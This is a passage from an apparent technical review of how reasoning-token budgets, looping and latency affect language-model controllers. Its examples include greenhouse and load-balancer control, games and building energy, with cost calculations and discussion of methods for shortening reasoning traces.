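The second figure, 99%, doesn't show that models never escape from loops, because the detector starts from the end of the trace and can't find a loop that the model entered and then left. A run that looped for 5,000 tokens and then produced an answer would count as free of loops. However, *Circular Reasoning* gives independent reasons to expect that models rarely escape.

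Twist and colleagues also report that 22% of all runs that used more than half the budget had no detected loop. Combined with the two earlier percentages, this gives an estimate of how many of these long runs overflowed. If that share is x, the looping share is 0.94x + 0.01(1 − x), which must equal 0.78, so x is about 0.83. Roughly five in six runs that passed 16,000 tokens therefore never answered, but about three quarters of those without a detected loop did. This makes a loop at the end of a trace a good reason to give up on it, and length alone a poor one.

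All these runs used temperature 0, where Pipis and colleagues found loops to be most common. Providers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, partly to avoid loops, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). The overflow rates are therefore probably higher than users would see with the same models at the recommended settings. Twist and colleagues did not repeat the runs at a higher temperature, so the size of the difference is unknown.

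### Overflow returns on the same questions

Randomness doesn't remove the problem, though. *Recursive Agentic Reasoning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three large models with a limit of 16,000 tokens per call. DeepSeek-V4-Pro returned no answer on 51.2% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, and on 36.1% of a set of olympiad problems. Qwen3.6-plus never ran out of tokens on the four benchmarks used to test it.

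The researchers then drew five answers per question at temperature 0.7 and took the most common one. Empty outputs don't count in this vote, so the result is empty only if all five samples are. On Humanity's Last Exam, all five of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's samples were empty on 32.2% of questions. If each sample had an independent 51.2% chance of being empty, this would happen on only 3.5% of questions (0.512⁵). Some questions must therefore cause an overflow nearly every time, while others do so only occasionally, and a retry mainly helps with the latter.

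The five samples raised the share of questions answered by 19 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 6.6 points, from 13.3% to 19.9%. Some of that accuracy gain presumably came from the voting itself. Both accuracy figures are somewhat low because the grading was strict.

The software that Zhang and colleagues used can also show a model its own unfinished trace and ask it to give a final answer. They suggest that this could recover many of the missing answers with far less compute than drawing five samples, but they don't report how often it worked.

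### Overflow with a tight budget

With a small enough budget, even a trace that is going well will overflow. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, measured this on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems. With reasoning on, 98.6% of Qwen3-8B's responses reached a limit of 256 tokens, and 62.6% reached a limit of 512. They divide accuracy at a budget b into two parts:

accuracy(b) = F(b) × accuracy of finished runs + (1 − F(b)) × accuracy of cut-off runs

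F(b) is the share of runs that finish within b tokens. At 512 tokens, F(b) is 0.374. Finished runs are 99.0% accurate and cut-off runs 31.8%, so overall accuracy is 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%. The cut-off runs score above zero only because the researchers took the last number in the unfinished text when they found no marked answer. A controller should not act on such a number, so the second term should be zero in that setting.

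With reasoning off and the same limit, the model was correct 93.1% of the time and used 152 tokens on average. If cut-off runs never give a correct answer and finished runs are still correct 99% of the time, reasoning has to finish in at least 94% of calls to match that accuracy (93.1 ÷ 99.0). In the experiment, the two modes reached equal accuracy only when the limit was 2,048 tokens.

Nie and colleagues conclude that larger models lose more from a tight limit, which seems to contradict the Qwen3 results above. At 512 tokens, switching reasoning on lowered the score of Qwen3-8B by 36 percentage points, Qwen3.5-27B by 77 and Qwen3.5-9B by 78. The larger drops were in the newer generation, which writes longer traces, and model size made almost no difference within that generation.

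Tight limits can distort research as well as controllers. In a June 2026 audit, *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues asked eleven models who had invented things like the radio and the telephone, with an output budget of 1,500 tokens. glm-5.1 gave a complete answer in only about 23% of cases, and minimax-m2.7 in about 80%. After the researchers switched reasoning off, the figures rose to about 95% and 99%.

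Only the glm-5.1 result isolates the effect of reasoning, because the researchers also doubled minimax-m2.7's token budget. Without reasoning, minimax-m2.7's responses averaged 1,049 tokens, so the original limit left about 450 tokens for reasoning before an answer of average length. Some of the incomplete outputs may therefore have been answers cut short rather than cases where reasoning used the whole budget.

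In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), a limit of 1,024 tokens almost reversed a finding. Reasoning appeared to make a model commit to wrong answers less often, but 31 of the responses were cut off before giving an answer, so they could not count as wrong. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, none of 210 responses were cut off, and the apparent benefit disappeared.

In *The Copy Ceiling*, O'Hare (2026) tested whether adding reference text to a prompt improves a model's answers. Qwen3.8-27B answered 117 questions with and without the added text, at temperature 0 and with a limit of 1,536 tokens. In 42 of the 234 responses, the model used the whole limit on reasoning and gave no answer. When O'Hare reran the affected questions with a limit of 4,096 tokens, only three responses still had no answer. In a second set of tests, which varied the added text, between 36% and 50% of responses had no answer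 at 1,536 tokens. With 4,096 tokens and one retry at 8,192, that share fell to between 1.8% and 5.4%.

Most of the traces that overflowed here had been making progress and needed only a few thousand more tokens. O'Hare attributes the overflow to the added text, arguing that longer or noisier prompts lead to longer traces, but his data don't establish this. He did not compare losses by prompt length, and in a separate task the added text halved the same model's generation time. Rodionov and colleagues also found that unrelated text usually shortens traces.

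### A production case in which more room did not help

In *When the model overthinks*, Lai describes a case at the software company HOAi. The evidence is the company's own account of its system. HOAi was using Gemini 3 Flash as an agent, meaning a model that calls software tools to carry out tasks, and noticed that the cost per task had risen by 37%. A normal call used fewer than 2,000 reasoning tokens, but the most expensive calls had used 16,000 and returned nothing.

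In one of these calls, a homeowner asked whether a special charge covered repainting a deck. The model wrote a paragraph about reviewing the question carefully and another about passing it to a manager. It then repeated the first paragraph word for word and went on like this until it ran out of tokens.

The calls failed with an error message about exceeding the output limit, so HOAi raised the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 and then to 65,000 tokens. The error rate stayed the same, and each failed call cost four times as much. The system also retried failed calls automatically, and the retries failed in the same way. With two retries, a task would have used roughly 190,000 tokens without producing an answer.

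HOAi then replayed 25 of the failed calls, and all 25 failed again. Lai concludes that the same input always causes the failure. The account doesn't give the temperature, and at temperature 0 an unchanged retry would probably produce much the same output.

Adding random characters to the request fixed some failing calls, but not reliably. It worked better to tell the model that its last attempt had used its whole token budget on reasoning, and to ask it to save tokens for the required output. According to Lai, this recovered 76% of the failing calls on the first attempt and 84% of the rest on the second, for a total of 92%.

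These figures don't agree. Recovering 84% of the remaining 24% would add 20 points and bring the total to 96%. For a total of 92%, the second attempt would have to recover only two thirds of the remainder. If the percentages refer to the 25 replayed calls, then 76%, 84% and 92% are exactly 19, 21 and 23 calls, so they could be running totals after the first, second and third attempts. That is a guess, and only the 76% is clear without interpretation.

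HOAi set the limit back to 16,000 tokens and sent the message after every overflow. Its cost per task fell by 30% within a day. Lai doesn't report whether the recovered calls chose the right action, and the random characters are the only comparison for the message. The message could have worked because of what it asked for, or partly because it changed the prompt.

Other developers report similar failures with the same family of models. *Gemini 3 Flash Preview* reports loops in 3–5% of requests when over a hundred were sent at once, and the loops used up limits of both 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. *Infinite looping Thinking steps for Gemini 3 APIs* reports that about 30% of requests for JSON output failed because the model kept checking the required format and never wrote the output. Both are forum posts, which people write when something breaks, so these rates are weak evidence about typical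 use.

### Raising the limit or stopping

More room helps a trace that is still progressing and multiplies the cost of one that loops. The cost per usable answer makes the difference concrete. If L is the number of tokens a call would need to finish, then with a budget of b tokens

tokens per usable answer = average of min(L, b) ÷ share of calls with L ≤ b

A call that never finishes adds b to the average and nothing to the share of usable answers.

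Suppose 95% of the greenhouse controller's calls finish in the usual 310 tokens, and 5% reach the 4,096-token limit without finishing. In one version of the example, these 5% are slow and would finish at 6,000 tokens, while in the other they loop and would never finish. An unchanged retry takes the same course as the original call. The guided retry, which adds HOAi's message, gets 76% of looping calls to finish in the usual 310 tokens. The example counts only output tokens.

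| Policy | Slow: tokens per usable answer | Slow: missing commands per 1,000 calls | Looping: tokens per usable answer | Looping: missing commands per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the limit at 4,096 | 526 | 50 | 526 | 50 |
| Raise it to 16,384 | 595 | 0 | 1,172 | 50 |
| Retry once, unchanged | 741 | 50 | 741 | 50 |
| Retry once with the message | not known | not known | 567 | 12 |
| Lower the limit to 1,000 | 363 | 50 | 363 | 50 |

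For the second row, the slow version uses 0.95 × 310 + 0.05 × 6,000 = 594.5 tokens per call, and every call succeeds. The looping version uses 0.95 × 310 + 0.05 × 16,384 = 1,113.7 tokens per call, and dividing by its success rate of 0.95 gives 1,172 tokens per successful call.

Lowering the limit uses the least compute of the policies in both versions, but it doesn't recover any failed calls. It makes sense if a fixed rule can supply the missing commands and the limit stays well above what successful calls need. There is no figure for the guided retry on slow traces. Its message asks the model to answer sooner, which might produce a command, but a worse one.

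In practice an operator will have a mixture of both kinds. Raising the limit from 4,096 to 16,384 costs 1,904 more tokens for each slow call, which then succeeds, and 12,288 more for each looping call, which doesn't:

extra tokens per extra answer = 1,904 + 12,288 × (looping calls ÷ slow calls)

If the greenhouse overflows were like those in O'Hare's first set, where at least 39 of 42 disappeared with a larger budget, each extra answer would take about 2,800 tokens. If 94% of them looped, as in the programming study, each extra answer would take about 194,000 tokens, even if every overflow without a loop finished. A guided retry at HOAi's first-attempt rate would take about 1,600 tokens per extra answer.

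The programming study's runs give a similar result without invented numbers. If five in six runs that passed 16,000 tokens never answered, the second half of the 32,000-token budget used between 70,000 and 100,000 tokens for each answer it produced. The number would be much lower for the larger Qwen3 models, which rarely ran out of budget.

An operator who can read the traces can check whether those that hit the limit end in repeated text. If the provider hides the traces, as many do, the operator can rerun a sample of failed calls with a limit two or three times as high. In this test, O'Hare's losses nearly disappeared, while HOAi's error rate did not change.

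## What long and repeated reasoning costs a controller

A model call that runs out of tokens returns no command. A call that finishes can also cause problems for the controller, because the system keeps changing while the model writes. A long reasoning trace can make the command late, and even a command that arrives on time is based on measurements taken before the trace began.

### The token ceiling

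A decision takes as long as the model needs to generate its output, plus some other delays: reading the sensors, sending the request, processing the prompt and carrying out the command. To fit into the control interval, it has to satisfy

other delays + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) ÷ generation speed ≤ control interval

Solving for the reasoning tokens gives the token ceiling, the length of the longest trace that still leaves time for the command:

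token ceiling = (control interval − other delays) × generation speed − answer tokens

The greenhouse controller takes 0.2 seconds to process the prompt, then generates 100 tokens a second, and its command takes 60 tokens. If it makes a decision every ten seconds and has no other delays, it can use at most (10 − 0.2) × 100 − 60 = 920 tokens for reasoning. One pass over the sensor readings takes 250 tokens, so three passes fit and a fourth makes the command late.

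| Control interval | Token ceiling | Passes that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 20 | 0 |
| 5 s | 420 | 1 |
| 10 s | 920 | 3 |
| 30 s | 2,920 | 11 |
| 5 min | 29,920 | 16, because of the output budget |

At intervals longer than about 41 seconds, the model reaches its output limit of 4,096 tokens before time runs out. At ten seconds, time runs out first, so raising the token limit doesn't help. A faster model completes no extra passes at five minutes because it still reaches the same token limit.

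The average call time understates how long a controller must allow for each call. Shioda and colleagues timed GPT-5's calls in their simulated office. The mean was 45 seconds, but one call in twenty took more than 66 seconds and the slowest took 94. All the calls fit within the five-minute interval. With a one-minute interval, the average call would still have finished on time, but more than one in twenty would have been late.

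### Missed decisions and outdated commands

Suppose the greenhouse controller makes five passes, which takes 13.3 seconds, and its interval is ten seconds. The number of decisions it loses depends on when the surrounding software starts the next call. If the software starts each call as soon as the last one ends, the controller makes 45 decisions in ten minutes instead of 60. If the software starts calls only at the scheduled times, each call takes up two intervals and the controller makes 30. With scheduled calls, running three seconds over loses as many decisions as running nine seconds over.

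A correctly reasoned decision can also be out of date by the time it arrives. Suppose a vent jams and the mean temperature, now 25.9 °C, rises by 0.01 °C a second, so that it passes the 26.0 °C limit after ten seconds. A controller that makes one pass decides after 3.3 seconds to leave the fan alone, which is still right. With five passes, the arithmetic is also correct, but the same decision arrives after 13.3 seconds, when the mean is 26.03 °C and the fan should be running at 60%. If the controller made a decision only every five minutes, the ten extra seconds would hardly matter, because either command would stay in force for minutes after the mean passed the limit.

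### A load balancer with ten seconds per decision

A load balancer is software that spreads incoming requests over several servers. Standard methods keep sending a server its share of requests even when some of its responses are errors. In *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy*, Chauhan and Pendyala (2026) used a language model to adjust these shares in the load balancer HAProxy. Every ten seconds, the model received each server's error rate, load and share of the traffic. It could change a share, drain a server (stop sending it new requests), bring a drained server back, or do nothing. Other software blocked drastic steps, such as draining two servers at once.

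Every third server returned errors on 5% of its requests throughout the ten-minute run, and the others returned none. Without a controller, between 1.4% and 2.0% of all requests failed. The best response was to drain the faulty servers and leave them drained.

Chauhan and Pendyala tested 15 open-weight models and two standard methods of sharing traffic in 224 runs, with three to nine servers. They ran the Qwen and Gemma models with reasoning on and off, and GPT-OSS 20B (called gpt-oss-20b in earlier sections) at three levels of reasoning effort. The Granite models have no reasoning mode. The table shows medians except in the last column.

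| Setting | Tokens per decision | Time between decisions | Decisions completed, of 60 | Reduction in errors | Failures avoided per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Gemma, reasoning off | 157 | 10 s | 60 | 86.6% | 762 |
| Qwen and Gemma, reasoning on | 1,546 | 12 s | 50 | 86.3% | 131 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low effort | 166 | 10 s | 60 | 88.5% | 1,214 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium effort | 689 | 10 s | 60 | 88.1% | 280 |
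| GPT-OSS 20B, high effort | 3,428 | 18 s | 27.5 | 74.0% | 93 |
| Granite | 87 | 10 s | 60 | 70.0% | 1,138 |

With reasoning on, the Qwen and Gemma models wrote ten times as much per decision and 73% of their runs fell behind schedule, yet the median reduction in errors stayed at about 86%. The effect varied by model family. Reasoning raised the reduction from 68.0% to 88.8% for Qwen3, lowered it from 90.9% to 86.0% for Gemma 4 and left it at about 85% for Qwen3.5. Chauhan and Pendyala attribute Qwen3's low figure without reasoning to its smallest models. But reasoning didn't reliably help small models. The worst configuration, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with reasoning on, caused nearly eight times as many failures as having no controller.

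Losing ten decisions out of 60 did little harm, probably because the fault was permanent. The models typically took one to two minutes to drain the first faulty server, and once the right servers were out of service, a missed decision changed nothing. Missed decisions would do more harm if the fault came and went.

GPT-OSS 20B is the clearer case, because only the effort setting changed. At medium effort, it wrote four times as much as at low effort, still completed all 60 decisions and did no better. At high effort, every run fell behind, the model completed fewer than half of its decisions, and the reduction in errors dropped to 74.0%. These timings fit the token ceiling, since 3,428 tokens in 18 seconds is about 190 a second, or some 1,900 in ten seconds for reasoning and answer together. Medium effort stays well below that limit and high effort far exceeds it. Completing 27.5 decisions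 in 600 seconds means one every 22 seconds, so some calls must have taken much longer than the typical 18.

Chauhan and Pendyala conclude that the missed decisions caused the drop. A model that checks the servers half as often finds faults later, and because it may drain only one server per step, it also needs several decisions to isolate three servers. This is plausible, but high effort might also have changed which actions the model chose. The study had only eight runs at each level of effort, and it did not include a condition that paused the traffic while the model reasoned, which would have separated the two explanations.

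Reasoning did seem to help in one respect. Exactly the faulty servers were out of service at the end of 38.4% of runs with reasoning and 22.3% of runs without it, although models with reasoning also reversed their decisions more often (8.6 against 6.1 times per run). This comparison is less controlled than the one in the table. The percentages match 43 and 25 out of 112 runs, and the groups only reach that size if GPT-OSS 20B counts as reasoning and Granite as not reasoning. Some of the gap may therefore come from Granite's weaker models, one of which never drained a server.

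The study covers one kind of fault, one control interval, one prompt and one random seed. All models ran on the same graphics card, and a faster card would shorten every response time. At twice the speed, GPT-OSS 20B at high effort would take about nine seconds in a typical cycle and might lose few decisions.

### Games that don't wait

Games let researchers vary the time pressure while keeping everything else the same. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced Real-Time Reasoning Gym, which has three games about crossing a road, eating apples that soon disappear and cooking with a partner. Each game moves on after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the model has finished. If the model hasn't given an action by then, the game applies a default, such as continuing in the same direction.

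Wen and colleagues compared a planning agent, which reasons for as long as it needs and then returns several moves, with a reactive agent, which has to answer within every step. They ran each agent 32 times per setting and scaled the scores so that 1 was the best result in each game. The planning agent scored 0.92 when the game moved on every 32,000 tokens, but only 0.05 when it moved on every 4,000. In one game of Snake, the snake kept moving while the agent planned from an old position, and the snake hit a wall when the agent carried out the plan.

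Time pressure did not affect the reactive agent, but its score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, so doing without long reasoning also has a drawback. The best results under pressure came from running both kinds of reasoning at once. One model planned without interruption while another chose a move at every step and could read the unfinished plan. This pair scored 0.90 at 32,000 tokens and 0.58 at 4,000, so a reasoning trace can be useful before it is complete.

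At the greenhouse controller's speed, 4,000 tokens take 40 seconds. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, tested much shorter intervals of 50 to 400 tokens, or half a second to four seconds at that speed. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B on the games Frogger and Snake in several ways. One version was trained in games that paused while it reasoned. Another had to act within each interval because the software cut off its reasoning at the limit. A third was trained in games that kept moving, slowly at first and then faster, and received each new game state while it was still reasoning.

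They then sorted the failures by cause. A real-time error means that the agent lost because it had not acted in time, such as when a car hit the waiting frog. A logic error means that it made a losing move. These are the results for a Frogger task that was not part of the training:

| Training | Tokens per interval | Real-time errors | Logic errors | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits | 400 | 50.8% | 0.0% | 49.2% |
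| Game waits | 50 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Reasoning cut off at the limit | 400 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| Reasoning cut off at the limit | 50 | 0.0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| Game keeps moving | 400 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 94.6% |
| Game keeps moving | 50 | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

The model trained without a clock never made a losing move but still lost half its games at the slowest setting. Cutting off its reasoning would have replaced late moves with bad ones. At 200 tokens, the version with the strict limit already made losing moves in 72% of games. Only the version trained in moving games kept both late and losing moves low, and it had no fixed number of tokens per move.

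On the Snake tasks used in training, receiving new game states during the trace raised the score from 0.56 to 0.94 when the model had 200 tokens per interval to reason, but only from 0.55 to 0.60 when it had 50. For a controller, this would also change what counts as re-analysis, since going over the sensors again is new work if fresh readings have arrived during the trace.

Schneider and colleagues found that agents that had learned to reason under time pressure matched or beat an agent that didn't reason, even at 50 tokens. This seems to conflict with the load-balancer results, where the setting with the least reasoning was usually as good as any. But the load-balancer models hadn't been trained under a deadline, and their task was simple enough that most of the capable ones solved it without reasoning. Schneider and colleagues tested a single small model in simple games, and their training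 method requires the trainer to adjust the game's speed, which isn't possible with a real greenhouse.

Both game studies measure time in tokens, whereas *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) measures it in seconds. Its agents rescue valuable objects from simulated fires, floods and storms. Most such simulations pause while the model computes. Zheng and colleagues ran each agent with this pause, then again with the simulation advancing 30 frames for every second of delay while the agent stood still. The scores here are averages over the three hazards, and a score of 1 would mean rescuing every object undamaged.

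| Agent | Score, simulation paused | Score, simulation running | Delay per decision | Actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.0 s | 26 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 2.5 s | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 4.0 s | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.07 | 13.1 s | 4 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score of the seven language models when the simulation waited and almost the worst when it didn't, while GPT-3.5 went from second worst to best. The load-balancer study lacks this comparison, which shows that delay alone can cancel out the benefit of better decisions. It doesn't show that reasoning caused the delay, because GPT-3.5 isn't a reasoning model and the delays also depend on each model's size and its provider's speed.

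### Controllers with time to spare

Buildings change slowly, so their controllers have time for long reasoning traces. In three runs of the simulated office over the same five summer days, GPT-5 used 6.8% to 7.4% less electricity than a controller that followed standard engineering rules. It also let in less outdoor air, and CO₂ stayed within the limit 93% to 95% of the time, compared with 97% under the rules. Part of this may come from the prompt, which allowed slightly higher CO₂ levels than the rules' target.

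The calls cost $22.45 for the five days, or about 3.7 cents per decision. In the run that Shioda and colleagues analyze most closely, GPT-5 saved 29 kilowatt-hours, so the saving would pay for the calls only if electricity cost more than 78 cents per kilowatt-hour. The same number of calls could save more in a larger building. A small neural network that writes no text, trained on the simulated building, saved 4.5% and improved both temperature and CO₂.

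Reasoning isn't always useful, even when a controller has enough time for it. At about 45 tokens a second, the smaller gpt-oss-20b could generate some 13,000 tokens in a five-minute interval, yet it used 5.6% more electricity than the rules and kept the office less comfortable. The question of what a command would do to the temperature or the CO₂ level comes up repeatedly in its traces but is never worked out. One check ends with "But we don't have dynamic model. We'll assume it's okay."

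Shioda and colleagues tested this weakness separately by giving gpt-oss-20b pairs of commands and asking it to predict the temperature and CO₂ five minutes later. Without reasoning, it got the direction of the difference right in 1 of 183 comparisons, mostly because it predicted the same value for both commands. With reasoning, it was right in 42% to 60% of comparisons, depending on the effect, which was still not enough for good control. GPT-5 could predict three of the four effects without reasoning tokens. Its better control may therefore come as much from what it had already learned as from the length of its traces, but the study didn't test this by running GPT-5 as a controller with reasoning off.

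An even slower task gives stronger evidence that reasoning can be worthwhile. In *Verifier-Based Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Reasoning Models for Thermal Energy Storage Control* (Shioda, Terashima and Nagai, 2026), models ran a heat pump that cools an office and can store cold water in a tank for later. Once an hour, the model chose one of four output levels. Choosing well requires planning ahead, because the carbon emissions from grid electricity vary over the day and the tank has limited capacity.

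| Controller | Emissions over three days |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no reasoning | 95.4 kg |
| No storage | 85.9 kg |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.5 kg |
| gpt-oss-20b after training on the task | 61.2 kg |
| GPT-5 | 60.9 kg |
| Conventional planning software | 60.9 kg |
| Exact optimum | 60.8 kg |

GPT-4o did worse than a building with no tank, while GPT-5 almost reached the optimum. The two models differ in much more than reasoning, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure what reasoning adds. Conventional software did as well as GPT-5 when the demand forecasts were accurate. In a single test, Shioda and colleagues made the forecasts 5% to 12% too low, and the software ran short of cooling. GPT-5, whose prompt included a warning about the forecasts, kept a reserve.

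The traces from this task come closest to evidence on re-analysis in a working controller. gpt-oss-20b usually began by restating the problem. After training on the task, it compared options and rechecked the same decision more often, and its emissions fell. In one later trace, it calculated that adding 149 kilowatt-hours to the 729 in the tank would exceed the capacity of 750, then checked the constraints again. For a controller with an hour per decision, the only downside of such checks is the price of the tokens. However, the training may have improved the decisions in other ways, and the researchers describe the traces without counting how often each kind of step occurs.

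### How much of the delay is re-analysis

The controller and game studies measure tokens, seconds, completed decisions and scores, but not what share of the traces was re-analysis. A trace of 3,428 tokens could contain one long comparison of nine servers or the same short comparison repeated many times, and the delay would be the same.

Figures from other tasks give a rough idea of how much time removing repetition could save. GPT-OSS 20B at high effort would have to write about 44% less to cut its typical cycle from 18 seconds to ten, and the Qwen and Gemma models would have to write about 17% less to cut theirs from 12 seconds to ten. If repetition made up 6% of these models' tokens, as in the corrected estimate from Li and colleagues' puzzles, removing all of it would shorten the cycles to about 17 and 11 seconds, which would still be late.

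Removing all the reasoning the model didn't need to reach its answer would save more time. Scalena and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b reached its answer after 43% to 68% of its tokens. Stopping there would shorten an 18-second cycle to between 8 and 12 seconds, which might or might not be enough. These estimates are crude because they come from logic puzzles and mathematics problems, not load balancing. The 6% also excludes plain restatements, so a controller that repeatedly copies its sensor readings could save more.

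An operator can test whether repeated analysis is making a particular controller miss decisions by labeling the repeated steps in a sample of its late calls and subtracting their tokens. If the shortened calls would have met the deadline, the repetition caused the misses. If they would still have been late, the task, the model or the interval has to change.

### The same decision in call after call

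Analyzing fresh readings in a new call isn't re-analysis, but the readings may differ from the previous ones only in the last digit. A greenhouse controller that makes 8,640 calls a day runs a full analysis each time, even though the mean will usually still be on the same side of the limit.

Repeated analysis can also undo a good decision, as happened with the load balancer. In 149 of the 224 runs, the model drained every faulty server and no healthy ones. But in 83 of those runs, at least one faulty server was back in service by the end, although the fault had not changed. Chauhan and Pendyala describe this as the controller second-guessing itself.

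However, the design of the task encouraged this behavior. The prompt instructed the model to restore a server's traffic gradually once its error rate had stayed at zero for several intervals. A drained server gets no new requests, so its error rate drops to zero whether or not anyone has repaired it. A model that analyzes the latest readings from scratch will tend to bring the server back, see the errors return and drain it again. The prompt included recent actions, but evidently this was not enough to stop the cycle. The models lacked a lasting record that this server had failed each time it came back.

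Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, start from the observation that agents with a limited list of moves keep meeting the same situations and work out the same decision each time. Their method has four steps:

1. Simple rules read each past conversation into a state, which contains only the facts that the decision depends on.
2. The software estimates from the records how likely each outcome of a move is, and what the move costs.
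3. A standard algorithm computes the move with the lowest expected total cost for every state.
4. When a new message arrives, the software looks up its state. If the state determines what to send, the software sends it without calling the model. Otherwise, the model handles the turn.

Vatsa and Eiers call a model that runs this way a Bellman language model, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. In their example, a phone customer can't send picture messages, and three settings could be responsible. Roaming is at fault in 75% of past cases and takes one question to check. Airplane mode and a wrong network setting are each at fault in 50%, and they take one and two questions. Dividing each probability by the number of questions gives 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so the software checks roaming first, then airplane mode, then the network setting. Over eight past cases, this order takes 21 customer turns,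 while the other five orders take 22 to 30.

On a benchmark of simulated phone support, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 96% of tasks by itself. With the computed decisions in place, it solved two more tasks, and model calls and cost per task both fell by about 98%. Qwen3.8-27B improved from solving 29% of tasks to solving 96%, with 93% fewer calls. Writing the computed decisions into the prompt also improved accuracy but saved nothing, because the model still had to process every turn.

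These savings depend on the kind of work. The method helped Vatsa and Eiers little in fixing bugs in the mathematics library SymPy, because most of the effort goes into writing code and few turns are decisions that a state can determine. In the phone-support tests, language models played the customers, and real customers may vary more. An operator can estimate the benefit beforehand by replaying old logs and counting the turns the stored decisions would have covered.

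A control loop like the greenhouse's should suit this method better than most conversations. The fan setting depends on whether the mean is above 26.0 °C, which an ordinary program can check almost instantly. If the program could handle 93% of calls, as in phone support, the daily bill for one-pass calls would fall from about $35 to about $2.50. The model would still handle unusual cases, such as a sensor reading that doesn't fit the others, but the state has to include whatever makes a case unusual. If it contains only the mean, the program will keep returning a fan setting of 60% while a broken sensor pushes the mean up, and the case will never reach the model.

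Zheng and colleagues reuse plans in a looser way. They point out that consecutive observations are often very similar, so asking the model about each one adds delay and repeats work. Their planner instead asks the model for a sequence of objects to rescue and works through it until the situation has changed too much:

staleness = λ_T S_T + λ_A S_A + λ_O S_O + λ_H S_H

The four S terms measure how much time has passed since the model made the plan, how far the agent has moved, how much the objects have changed and how much the hazard has changed. Each λ weights one term. When the total reaches a set threshold, the software discards the plan and calls the model again. This cut the average delay per decision to 0.4 seconds. The agent rescued 0.40 of the available value, compared with 0.25 for the best of the language models called for every decision. Adding a second model that checked the current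 action in the background raised the score to 0.44.

The score compares the current observation with the one from when the plan was made, so small changes add up. Comparing each observation only with the previous one could miss a slow drift. A similarity threshold can still fail near a limit. If the greenhouse mean rises from 25.95 to 26.05 °C, the readings hardly change but the right command does. Storing decisions by state would catch this if the state includes the limit.

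### What caching the prompt saves

Prompt caching avoids repeated work only on the input. The model can reuse a cached prompt up to the first changed character and has to process everything from there on again. Instructions and limits should therefore come first and fresh readings last. This order also makes the limits available to the model when it processes the readings.

The reasoning trace comes after the readings, so new readings require a new trace. A cached prompt does not contain the reasoning, so the model generates its entire output again even when the readings are identical.

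If 400 of the greenhouse prompt's 500 tokens are fixed instructions that the provider caches at no extra charge, each call on GPT-6.2 Sol costs about $0.0008 less. A five-pass call then costs $0.0133 instead of $0.0141, which is about 5% cheaper. Cutting the five passes to one saves $0.0100, about thirteen times as much. Caching helps even less with the deadline. Processing the whole prompt takes 0.2 seconds, so even if caching removed that delay, the token ceiling would rise by 20 tokens.

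The software could also put the previous call's conclusion into the next prompt, since input is cheaper and faster than output. This saves time and money only if the model relies on the earlier analysis where it still holds, instead of writing it out again. The load-balancer models were given their own recent actions and still kept reversing them, so an operator would have to test whether a controller uses earlier conclusions well.

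## Training models to reason more briefly

Training can shorten the reasoning trace a model writes, while stored decisions and cached prompts only save work around the call that produces it. The training happens once, and every later call benefits without extra software.

### A price per token

The simplest method adds a length penalty to the reward in reinforcement learning:

reward = correctness − λ × tokens

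Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is the penalty subtracted from the reward for each token. The penalty gives the model an incentive to stop, which a reward for correctness alone doesn't provide in Zhai and colleagues' theorem. At λ = 0.0001, 2,000 more tokens reduce the reward by 0.2, so they increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than 20 percentage points.

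One pass over the greenhouse sensors takes 250 tokens, which reduces the reward by 0.025 at this penalty. A second pass of the same length is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of the right command by more than 2.5 percentage points. If the first pass is nearly always right, the second can't improve on it by that much, and training should remove the second pass.

The same price can do a lot of damage elsewhere. The figures in this comparison are invented:

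| Task | Short trace | Long trace | Long trace pays if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse command | 250 tokens, 98% right | 1,250 tokens, 99.5% right | 0.000015 |
| Contest problem | 2,000 tokens, 20% right | 10,000 tokens, 60% right | 0.00005 |
| Harder contest problem | 2,000 tokens, 5% right | 10,000 tokens, 15% right | 0.0000125 |

At λ = 0.0001, the short trace earns a higher reward on all three tasks. This works for the greenhouse task but lowers accuracy on the first contest problem by 40 points. Lowering λ to 0.00003 would avoid that loss and still remove the controller's four extra passes. No value of λ can both remove those passes and keep the long trace on the harder problem. Keeping that trace requires λ to be below 0.0000125, and at such values the controller's extra passes also increase the total reward.

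Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, started from a model that used about 14,000 tokens per AIME problem. With a penalty of λ = 0.0001 per token, the total penalty would be 1.4, more than the reward for a correct answer, so the model would do best to guess immediately.

### Length compared with other attempts

Arora and Zanette avoid this by comparing each right answer only with other right answers to the same problem:

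reward = correctness × (1 − α × σ(z)), where z = (tokens − mean) ÷ standard deviation

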